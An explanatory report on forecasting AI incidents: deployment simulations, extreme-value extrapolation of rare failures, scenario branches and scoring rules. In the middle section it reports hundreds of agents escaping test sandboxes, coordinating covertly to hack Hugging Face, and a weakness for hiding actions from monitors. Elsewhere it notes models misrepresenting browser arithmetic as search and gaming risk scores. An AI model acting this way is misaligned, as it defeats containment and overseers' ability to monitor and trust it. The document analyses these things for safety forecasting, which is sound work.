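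Two other figures are weaker evidence for the simulation than they look, because persistence does about as well on both for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a median of about 1.5 for both the simulation and persistence. The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will score well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for persistence.

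### Predicting the direction of change

Persistence never predicts a rise or a fall, so the researchers used another baseline to test whether the simulation gets the direction right. This baseline uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and predicts a rise if the new model fails more of them than the old one did. Among disallowed-content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the baseline in 7 of 13 (54%).

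Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. The other nine come from earlier releases, for which the researchers made their forecasts after the fact. Three of the baseline's six misses concern extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test prompts, so the baseline could not predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and the baseline in 7 of 10. The simulation still does better, but by a much smaller margin than 92% to 54%.

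### The worst miss and who ran the test

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The persistence forecast of 11 was also too low, but only by a factor of about three.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations, where a perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real product, and much less from changes in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since removed the difference they suspect caused most of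 the error, but only forecasts for later releases can show whether that worked.

In three of the categories with large changes (calculator hacking, emotional reliance, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions), the simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it rose. The last two matter a good deal for forecasting incidents because they resemble the chatbot cases in the incident databases.

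OpenAI ran this study on its own models, with private conversations and its own graders, so outsiders can't repeat it. The team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation after release and registered the main forecasts on 20 April. No one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, which protects against fitting the forecasts to the results. Only the March forecasts were made entirely before release, and they didn't beat persistence either (11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64).

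Outsiders can run a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. For the same three models, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, versus 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The gap is much wider for behaviours tied to agents. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors in the six most agent-related categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest. They attribute this to how few of the old conversations involve tools or long tasks.

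Agents are difficult to simulate even with private data. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools, and letting an untested model use live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another AI model to simulate the tools' responses, drawing on about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. When this model had access to the original session, the code and a store of past tool results, a judge model picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Without those resources, the figure was 11.6%. They used the method to forecast misbehaviour by GPT-5.5 agents, but the study does not compare the forecasts with what those agents did after release.

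### Extrapolating to failures too rare to observe

OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit would still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. To forecast such failures, a developer needs information from tests that produced no failures.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the failure rate from each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single reply to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one test might still comply once in 10,000 tries. Two prompts that the model refused in testing might have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion, and that difference is informative.

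The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000 prompts.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Rank the scores. About 1 prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest score, and about 1 in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: **log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = a × ψ + b.**
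5. Extend the line to rarer prompts, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. If that type is the Gumbel, the line is straight among the highest scores. Jones and colleagues have reasons to expect a Gumbel here but have not proved it.

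In the following example, the first two rows are measurements and the others are extrapolated along the line through them. Because of how the scores are defined, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in rarity, here from 6 to 4 and then to about 2.7.

| How rare the prompt is | Chance that one reply shows the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
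| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no failures, yet the forecast is that a deployment with a million prompts will include one that produces a failure about once in 15 tries. Extrapolating along the line magnifies small measurement errors. If the second row were 1 in 100,000, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 prompt would drop from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 3,000. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it less sensitive to these errors, but all ten points come from the same small test set.

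Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 AI-written prompts for each. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

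| Quantity forecast | Average error, line | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure in the deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 means a typical forecast of the highest probability was off by a factor of about 50. Forecasts of that quantity were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The line gave estimates that were too low in 34% of cases and the bell curve in 72%, which matters because underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates.

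Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but excludes other wordings of the same answer. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a key term, and the average error fell to 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. They also applied the method to multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, where the average error for the highest probability was 0.06. Probabilities in these tests were often much larger, which leaves less room for errors of many powers of ten.

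The deployments in the study were at most 1,000 times as large as the test sets. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends the line over six powers of ten instead of three, and no one has checked whether it stays straight that far. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail.

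The expected number of failures is the sum of the elicitation probabilities over all uses, so a forecaster needs more than the highest probability. One use of a prompt that always elicits a failure adds one to that sum, as do a million uses of prompts that each elicit a failure once in a million tries.

### Later tests and extensions

The method did less well in an outside test on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example with a small model, Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to 250 prompts and checked it on 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

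They trace the errors to three sources. Chance in the test set usually makes the forecast slightly too high when the line is fitted to ten points. A tail that curves can make it too high or too low. The most dangerous source is a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set, because the line is then fitted only to ordinary prompts and the forecast is always too low. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that software had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

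This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high. They generated all the prompts for a topic from one set of instructions, so even the rare prompts were probably of a familiar kind. Chatbot users write more varied prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures fall near the line, instead of changing the forecast. This cut the squared error on the toxic prompts to about a third of its previous value. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by misbehaving later in its reply.

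Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, carry out the first step with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model would need. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample replies from the copy, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. This method, called *importance sampling*, requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

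The measurements also show that a single run reveals little. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once. When asked each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, often changed the chance of a harmful reply by several powers of ten.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and they report a close match. This is an easy test of extrapolation because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, and a random split puts different wordings of the same request in both groups.

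A more recent method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, find the worst replies in a sample, generate more prompts similar to those that caused them, and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes the first of four thresholds, and one in ten of those that pass each threshold also passes the next, the probability of passing all four is 1 in 10,000. They estimated such probabilities for very long or repetitive replies with as few as 200 runs. But they generate the prompts from random numbers and say the results are not estimates of how often these replies occur in deployment, so multiplying the probabilities by a forecast of real use would give a meaningless number.

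### From misbehaviour to incident

Graded misbehaviour does not always cause harm, so even a perfect forecast of it would not be a forecast of incidents. When ChatGPT does arithmetic in a browser and presents the result as if it came from a web search, the grader counts a failure, but usually nobody is harmed. Whether a chatbot's failure causes harm depends on what the user does next. The booking agents' failures are closer to incidents, because charging a customer for something they didn't order is itself harmful.

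Some incidents also follow from replies that a grader would accept, as when a fraudster uses a politely written letter to cheat someone. The full calculation is therefore

**expected incidents = uses × [m × h₁ + (1 − m) × h₀],**

where m is the share of replies that fail, h₁ is the chance that a failing reply leads to an incident, and h₀ is the same chance for an acceptable reply. The tests in this section estimate only m.

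For GPT-5.4, the observed rate of replies that reinforce delusions or mania was 5.2 per 100,000, or 52,000 in a billion replies. If 1 in 100 of these leads to an incident, there will be 520 incidents. If 1 in 100,000 does, there will probably be one or none. A 1.5-fold error in m matters little compared with this thousandfold difference. If h₁ is 1 in 1,000 and h₀ is 1 in 10 million, the failing replies cause 52 incidents and the acceptable ones cause about 100.

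Grading errors also matter. If the grader wrongly fails one acceptable reply in 10,000, it adds 10 false failures per 100,000 replies, about twice the 5.2 in the example. OpenAI used the same grader before and after release, so its comparison would not have revealed a constant error of this kind, but the error would inflate an estimate of incidents. The number of failing replies also differs from the number of incidents. Someone who spends a month discussing a delusion with a chatbot may receive hundreds of failing replies, which a database would list as one incident.

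A developer could estimate h₁ by following up a sample of failing conversations, checking complaints, refunds or the user's next messages to see what happened. This works for wrong charges but poorly for harm that happens offline. The developer could also divide an older model's recorded incidents by its graded failures and apply the ratio to the new model. That ratio includes the probability that an incident is reported, and it usually rests on very few incidents. With three recorded incidents, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8.

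Such a ratio can also change quickly. In Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for chatbots and self-harm, harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, while matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold. A forecaster who knew in advance that conversations would rise 1.7-fold, and applied the 2024 ratio of entries to conversations, would have predicted about 3 entries for 2025, when there were actually 12.

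## Where the two forecasts diverge

A trend-based forecast can survive a jump in reporting if another factor happens to offset it. The recorded count is the product of exposure, hazard rate and reporting probability, so it grows each year by the product of their growth factors:

**growth of recorded count = growth of exposure × growth of hazard rate × growth of reporting probability.**

A trend-based forecast assumes that this product keeps its past value, while a scenario-conditioned forecast sets each factor separately. The two agree exactly when the scenario's factors multiply to the past product. If they don't, and the factors stay the same from year to year, then after n years

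**scenario forecast ÷ trend forecast = (scenario's product ÷ past product)ⁿ.**

Suppose that exposure has grown 1.6-fold a year, the hazard rate has fallen by 15% a year, and the reporting probability has risen by 6.6% a year. Reported incidents have then grown about 1.45-fold a year (1.6 × 0.85 × 1.066). If exposure starts to grow 2.5-fold a year, extrapolating that trend still gives the right count if the hazard rate falls by 46% a year instead of 15%. A forecaster who looked only at the record would see nothing unusual, even though the technology had become far more widespread and far safer per use.

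The growth rate of total incidents can change even when each type of incident grows at a constant rate. Suppose 20 of this year's 300 incidents involve AI agents and these grow 2.15-fold a year, while the other 280 grow 1.4-fold. The total rises by 45% in the first year, then faster each year as agents account for a larger share of incidents. After five years there are about 2,420 incidents, whereas constant growth of 45% would give about 1,920.

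### Four futures for the same 300 incidents

The following example is invented. A database recorded 300 incidents this year, and the three factors have grown as above. The forecaster considers four futures:

| Branch | Exposure, per year | Hazard rate, per year | Reporting, per year | Recorded incidents in five years | Actual incidents compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | × 1.6 | × 0.85 | × 1.066 | about 1,920 | × 4.7 |
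| Use levels off | × 1.15 | × 0.85 | × 1.0 | about 270 | × 0.9 |
| Agents spread | × 2.5 | × 0.85 | × 1.066 | about 17,900 | × 43 |
| Reporting law | × 1.6 | × 0.85 | × 1.066, and × 5 once | about 9,600 | × 4.7 |

The highest count is 67 times the lowest, although all four branches start from the same record and the same rate of safety improvement. The reporting law makes the recorded count five times as high without increasing the number of incidents that happen.

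If the law takes effect in the first year, the law scenario gives a higher incident count than the agent scenario for three years. The agent scenario gives the higher count from the fourth year on, because the law raises the count only once, while the spread of agents raises it relative to the trend by another 56% each year, compounded.

In some branches, multiplying the factors can also give too high a count. No law can raise reporting fivefold if journalists and companies already report more than a fifth of incidents. To record 17,900 incidents a year, the AI Incident Database would have to add about 49 a day, and it has been adding fewer than two a day. Unless its editors automated their work, the reporting probability would fall as incidents rose, and the recorded count would be well below 17,900.

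Now suppose the forecaster gives the branches probabilities:

| Branch | Probability | Recorded incidents | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 0.4 | 1,920 | 770 |
| Use levels off | 0.3 | 270 | 80 |
| Agents spread | 0.1 | 17,900 | 1,790 |
| Reporting law | 0.2 | 9,600 | 1,920 |
| Mean | | | about 4,560 |

The median is about 1,920, because 30% of the probability lies below that count and 30% above it. The mean is more than twice as high. The agent branch has a 10% probability but accounts for 39% of the mean, because its count is more than nine times the trend's. Its share of the mean rises to 59% when the forecast is measured in actual incidents.

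This makes the mean very sensitive to a probability that nobody can estimate well. Each percentage point that the forecaster moves from the trend branch to the agent branch adds about 160 incidents to the mean. Moving ten points, which doubles the agent branch's probability to 20%, raises the mean to about 6,160 and does not change the median. Two forecasters who agree on every number in the first table could therefore publish means that differ by a third, only because one gives agents a 10% chance of spreading this fast and the other gives them 20%.

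The trend-based forecast is a good median here only because the trend branch is in the middle. If the forecaster gave the levelling-off branch a probability above 50%, the median would drop to 270.

After one year, the expected counts are already about 435 for the trend, 293 if use levels off, 680 if agents spread, and 2,175 under the reporting law. These differences are much larger than chance would produce if incidents were independent. But a count of 680 would not prove that agents were spreading, because a 56% increase in reporting would produce the same count.

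### The crash a week that never came

All four branches assume that the hazard rate keeps falling by 15% a year. If it stopped falling, the trend branch would reach about 4,330 instead of 1,920. Nobody has a long record of hazard rates for AI, and even the long record that aviation had in the 1990s was little help in predicting how the rate would change afterward.

In December 1997, the National Civil Aviation Review Commission, created by the US Congress, published a forecast of airliner accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Safe Flight into the Next Millennium* (1998) reprints the safety part of its report. Large jets made about 16.3 million flights worldwide in 1997, and the Commission expected more than 25 million by 2010. The rate of hull losses, accidents that destroy the aircraft, had stayed between one and three per million departures for 30 years. The Commission calculated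 that if the current rate continued, a large jet would have an accident somewhere in the world every seven to ten days. In the United States, catastrophic accidents would rise from three or four a year to six or seven.

Airlines had the same fear. They expected traffic to double by 2010 and major crashes to average one a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World Airlines Meet to Discuss Safety*. The article gives 19 aircraft losses for 1996. Doubling that gives 38 a year, or about one every ten days, so the forecast was somewhat high even if the accident rate stayed constant.

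A trend-based forecast would also have predicted an increase. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, fitted a line to the annual number of fatal accidents from 1980 to 1996, leaving out Eastern-built aircraft and operators from the former Soviet states. The number had risen by 32%, mainly because traffic had grown. Extending that line to 2010 would have added roughly another quarter. But this agreement was no reason to trust either forecast more, because both assumed that traffic would keep growing and that the accident rate would not improve.

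Traffic did keep growing. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 33.1 million departures in 2025, about twice the Commission's figure for 1997. But the accident rate fell. The airlines' trade association reported 0.61 hull losses per million flights of Western-built jets in 2010, 42% lower than in 2001 (*Aircraft Accident Rate is Lowest in History, still Room for Improvement*, 2011). At the 2010 rate, the 25 million flights the Commission expected would result in about 15 accidents a year, or one every 24 days.

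The improvement continued after 2010. Boeing lists six hull losses for 2025, an average of one every two months. The list excludes the crash of Air India Flight 171, whose cause was still undetermined. Between the last two decades, departures rose 22% while hull losses fell by nearly half.

Modest yearly improvements were enough to turn a forecast rise in accidents into a decline. The Commission's forecast of one accident every seven to ten days implies a rate of 1.5 to 2.1 accidents per million flights in 1997. If the trade association counted similar accidents, the rate needed to fall by only 6% to 9% a year to reach 0.61 by 2010. Traffic needed to grow by about 3.3% a year to reach 25 million flights, so the fall in the rate more than offset the growth in traffic.

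The Commission had stated its condition openly and hoped it wouldn't hold. It called more frequent accidents unacceptable and supported a White House commission's goal of cutting the fatal-accident rate by 80% in ten years. The GAO, which audits for Congress, later made a similar forecast that the United States would have nine fatal commercial accidents a year by 2007 if flight hours grew as projected and the rate didn't fall. Many people scoffed at the 80% goal, according to AviationPros' *U.S. on Pace to Cut Accidents by 80%* (2006), but in 2006 the Federal Aviation Administration said the country was on course to meet it. Arkansas Online (2007) reported that fatal crashes had fallen by 65% in a decade. By then there were so few crashes to learn from that safety experts were studying data from safe flights.

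The warning assumed a constant accident rate, and the rate changed, so the warning was not a failed forecast. Airlines were also adopting better equipment, including systems that alert pilots to nearby mountains and buildings, so the warning does not explain the whole improvement. But someone who had read "an accident every seven to ten days" as a prediction for 2010 would have been badly mistaken. A forecaster who holds the hazard rate of AI constant should say whether they expect it to stay constant or are describing what will happen if nobody acts.

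### When agents act together

The agent branch assumes that 2.5 times as many agent-hours bring 2.5 times as many chances of an incident. That is true if each agent succeeds or fails independently, but in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents failed together.

OpenAI was testing agents' ability to hack in environments meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet, but agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a days-long hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, a short time to investigate a complicated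 event. About 1,200 agents were in contact and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

Agents may fail together because they share a cause, such as the same underlying model or the same badly designed task. TechCentral.ie quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, who said that researchers essentially triggered the incident by giving the models roughly 200 impossible tasks. Agents may also influence each other, as the agents in this incident did by sharing what they had found.

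Sharing discoveries changes how risk grows with the number of agents. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its environment, and any agent that finds one tells all the others, who also escape. With 120 agents, the chance that at least one finds a way out is 11%, and the expected number of escaping agents is about 14. With 1,200 agents, the chance is 70% and the expected number is about 840. Having ten times as many agents makes an escape about six times as likely but increases the expected number of escaping agents about 60 times. A developer who measured a hazard rate per agent-hour in small groups and applied it to large ones would therefore overestimate how often escapes occur if counting incidents, and underestimate how many agents escape if counting agents.

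Dependence also widens the prediction interval. If a forecaster expects 1,400 agents to misbehave in a year and they act independently, the number will be between about 1,330 and 1,470 in 95% of years. If they misbehave only in groups of 700, the forecaster should expect two attacks a year, and 95% of years will have between zero and four attacks, or 0 to 2,800 agents. About one year in seven will have no attacks, and a persistence forecast made after such a year would be zero.

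Statisticians handle groups like these by calculating how many independent trials would give the same amount of information:

**effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].**

Here n is the number of agents, m is the size of each group, and ρ is the correlation between two agents in the same group, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for agents that always behave alike. For a single group of 1,200 agents with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 10. A test with no failures among 1,200 independent agents would rule out failure rates above about 0.25%, by the 3/n rule, but with 10 agents it would rule out only rates above about 26%.

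No one has published a value of ρ for AI agents, and one attack isn't enough to estimate it. A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by measuring exposure in groups of agents that can reach each other. This requires knowing which agents can reach each other, and OpenAI had believed that these agents could not.

### One attack or seven hundred

The attack also shows how much a count depends on its unit:

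| What the forecaster counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database | 1 |
| Platforms breached | 5 |
| Entries in the OECD's monitor | at least 7 |
| Agents that took part | about 700 |

The AI Incident Database covers the whole attack in one record, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports attached. Its editors don't create a new record for a "variant", an incident with the same causes, harms and AI system as one already recorded. They also used one record for a September 2026 case in which OpenAI agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites 53 times.

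The OECD's software created its entries for the attack between 20 July and 6 August. The summary of the earliest, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), doesn't mention OpenAI, which acknowledged the next day that the agents were its own. Later summaries give different dates for the attack. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) gives 11 to 13 July, while *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) gives 22 July.

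Two OECD entries from 28 July also describe the victims differently. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) refers to four platforms besides Hugging Face, while *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) names a customer of one other company. These differences probably explain why software that compares summaries failed to recognise that the entries describe the same event.

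Seven entries hardly matter in a monitor that adds hundreds a month. But there are few escapes by AI agents, so a forecaster who tracks only those would start from a July count that was several times too high. A forecaster who estimates the hazard rate from the AI Incident Database could make the opposite mistake, because one attack by 700 agents gets the same weight as one agent deleting one customer's files.

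### Companies can stop

In the levelling-off branch, exposure can stop growing because demand for AI runs out or because a company chooses to cut it. OpenAI chose to cut exposure twice within about two months of the attack.

In August 2026, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it worked on smaller ones. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after pausing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

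A curve fitted to past use could not have predicted either pause, because safety incidents caused both. A scenario can include a rule that a serious escape in one month lowers exposure in the next. OpenAI has in effect published such a rule by promising to slow or stop developing or deploying systems it can't adequately safeguard. A forecaster still has to judge how often the company will keep that promise and for how long.

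These two pauses lasted 25 days in total, which was too short to change a five-year forecast much. If exposure in the agent branch stopped growing for that long and then resumed its growth of 2.5-fold a year, the count after five years would be about 6% lower, or roughly 16,800 instead of 17,900. The August pause also didn't stop all of OpenAI's research. A pause in training mainly reduces the exposure for incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which happen inside a developer's own systems. Customers kept using the models already on the market, so there was no reason to change a forecast of chatbot harms or deepfake fraud.

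The changes OpenAI made during the September pause may matter more than the lost days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to escape, then fixed the flaws they found. If the fixes work, they have lowered the hazard rate per agent-hour, and that effect will outlast the pause. Outsiders can't yet confirm that they work. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Such a weakness affects the reporting probability as well as the hazard rate, because agents that cause an incident can also hide it.

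A pause can even raise the recorded count. The OECD lists the August slowdown as a separate entry, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), so a step that reduced risk added to its total. OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and according to The Straits Times it has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Reports of that earlier activity may reach the databases while exposure is falling. One new record per organisation in the AI Incident Database would add almost a quarter to the 438 incidents that Elbashir and colleagues forecast for 2026, but the count would rise by only one if the editors treated all the cases as variants of one failure.

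## Scoring forecasts when only one scenario happens

Five years from now, anyone will be able to compare the trend forecast of 1,920 incidents with the AI Incident Database's count for that year. If a forecaster instead gave a count for each of four scenarios, at most one of those counts can be tested, because the other scenarios won't have happened. Even the forecast for the closest scenario may be hard to score. Exposure won't grow by exactly the stated factor each year, so a forecaster whose number was wrong can reply that the scenario didn't quite happen.

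*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls a conditional forecast *observationally correct* if it gives the right probabilities under every condition that has some chance of occurring, and *counterfactually correct* if it gives the right probabilities under conditions that have no chance of occurring. Data can test only observational correctness. A forecast for a single year is tested even less, because only one condition occurs.

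### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number, and here lower is better. The rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives them a worse expected score.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that next year's count will exceed 400. The *Brier score* is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Leaving out the squaring looks harmless, but it rewards exaggeration:

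| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected gap, not squared |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) describes a similar problem. If forecasters are scored by the height of their probability curve at the value that occurs, they do best by exaggerating the probability of the values they think most likely. Scoring them by the logarithm of that height removes the incentive. The paper also states that under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster with extra information gets a better expected score than one without it, provided both use what they have as well as possible. A forecaster who knows which products companies plan to launch should therefore score better in the long run than one who only extrapolates past records, if the plans help predict incident rates and the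 forecaster uses them well.

### Scoring a mixture against a trend

If the forecaster gives each scenario a probability, the weighted sum of the scenario forecasts (the mixture) is an ordinary forecast that anyone can score. The *log score* is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In the table, the mixture uses the probabilities from the earlier example (40% for the trend, 30% for use levelling off, 20% for the reporting law and 10% for the spread of agents), and each future is assumed to fall in its own range. The trend forecaster is fairly confident that the trend will continue.

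| Recorded incidents in year five | Trend forecast | Mixture | Trend's score | Mixture's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 5% | 30% | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 to 3,999 | 90% | 40% | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 4,000 to 12,999 | 4% | 20% | 3.22 | 1.61 |
| 13,000 or more | 1% | 10% | 4.61 | 2.30 |

If the mixture's probabilities are right, the mixture has an expected score of 1.28 and the trend has one of 2.05. The trend still gets the better score 40% of the time, so one year's result isn't enough to show which forecaster is better. The trend has the better expected score only if the chance of a count between 1,000 and 3,999 is above about 69%, assuming the other three ranges keep their relative odds.

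A mixture can get a bad score because its scenario probabilities were wrong or because its conditional forecasts were. The log score can separate these if the forecaster has written down a rule for deciding which scenario occurred:

**−log P(scenario and count) = −log P(scenario) − log P(count given the scenario).**

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that agents spread and, if they do, a 50% chance that the incident count falls in a particular range. If agents do spread and the count falls in that range, the total score is 3.0, of which 2.3 comes from the 10% given to the scenario and 0.7 from the 50% given to the range.

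A forecaster who publishes no probabilities can still earn the second term, but scoring only the scenario that occurs creates a problem when the forecast affects which scenario occurs. Suppose a company will read the forecast before deciding whether to remove its booking agents' spending limit. The forecaster knows how the agents behave with the limit but has little idea how they would behave without it. By predicting a disaster if the limit is removed, the forecaster can persuade the company to keep it, and then only the easy forecast is scored. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail in such settings. One of their remedies, which works under certain conditions, is to reward the forecaster for how well the company's decision turns out and add a suitably scaled proper score.

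Conditional forecasts have an advantage when people act on forecasts. A forecast of many Covid-19 cases can lead governments to impose distancing rules that keep cases low, which makes the forecast wrong. Boeken and colleagues show that a forecast of cases with and without the rules can still be correct, as long as publishing it affects cases only by changing whether governments impose the rules. The 1997 warning of an airliner accident every seven to ten days was also conditional.

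### Rerunning the model with what happened

Forecasters can test a scenario model by replacing its exact input with the real value once it is known. This is a better test than arguing about whether the scenario came about. Suppose a forecaster expected exposure to double and predicted 500 incidents, but exposure tripled and the database recorded 600. The forecaster reruns the unchanged model with the real exposure and compares the result with 600.

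| | Growth in exposure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | × 2 | 500 |
| Rerun | × 3 | 750 |
| Observed | × 3 | 600 |

The total error then splits into two parts:

**observed − forecast = (rerun − forecast) + (observed − rerun).**

The scenario input contributed an error of +250 incidents and the model contributed −150, so they partly cancelled and left a net error of +100. A forecaster who saw only the net error might conclude that the model's incident rate was too low and raise it by 20%, enough to move the forecast from 500 to 600. But the rate was already 25% too high, so the revised model would forecast 50% too many incidents the next time the exposure input was right. Chance is unlikely to explain the model's error, because a count of independent incidents with an expected value of 750 would rarely differ from it by more than about 55.

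The same method works for safeguards. If better safeguards also cut the real hazard rate by 10%, and the forecaster hadn't assumed this, the rerun gives 675 and the model error shrinks to −75. However, the share of the scenario error assigned to each input depends on which input is replaced first. Replacing exposure first gives +250 for exposure and −75 for safeguards, while replacing safeguards first gives −50 for safeguards and +225 for exposure. Ratios avoid this problem, at least in a model that only multiplies its inputs. Exposure was 1.5 times the assumed level, safeguards multiplied the hazard rate by 0.9, and the remaining model error is a factor of about 0.89. Their product is 1.2, which is the observed 600 divided by the forecast 500.

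Economists call the original forecast *ex ante* and the rerun *ex post*. Giles (2013) warns that predicting the inputs can be a major source of error. A trend-based forecast's only input is time, which doesn't need to be predicted. The textbook chapter *Forecasting with regression* points out that the two versions are identical in this case, so a rerun cannot show why a trend failed.

The rerun depends on knowing the actual inputs. If exposure is known only to have grown between 2.5-fold and 3.5-fold, the rerun gives anywhere from 625 to 875 incidents, and the model's miss is anywhere from −25 to −275. Exposure also has to be estimated from data other than the incident record, or the rerun will match the outcome by construction.

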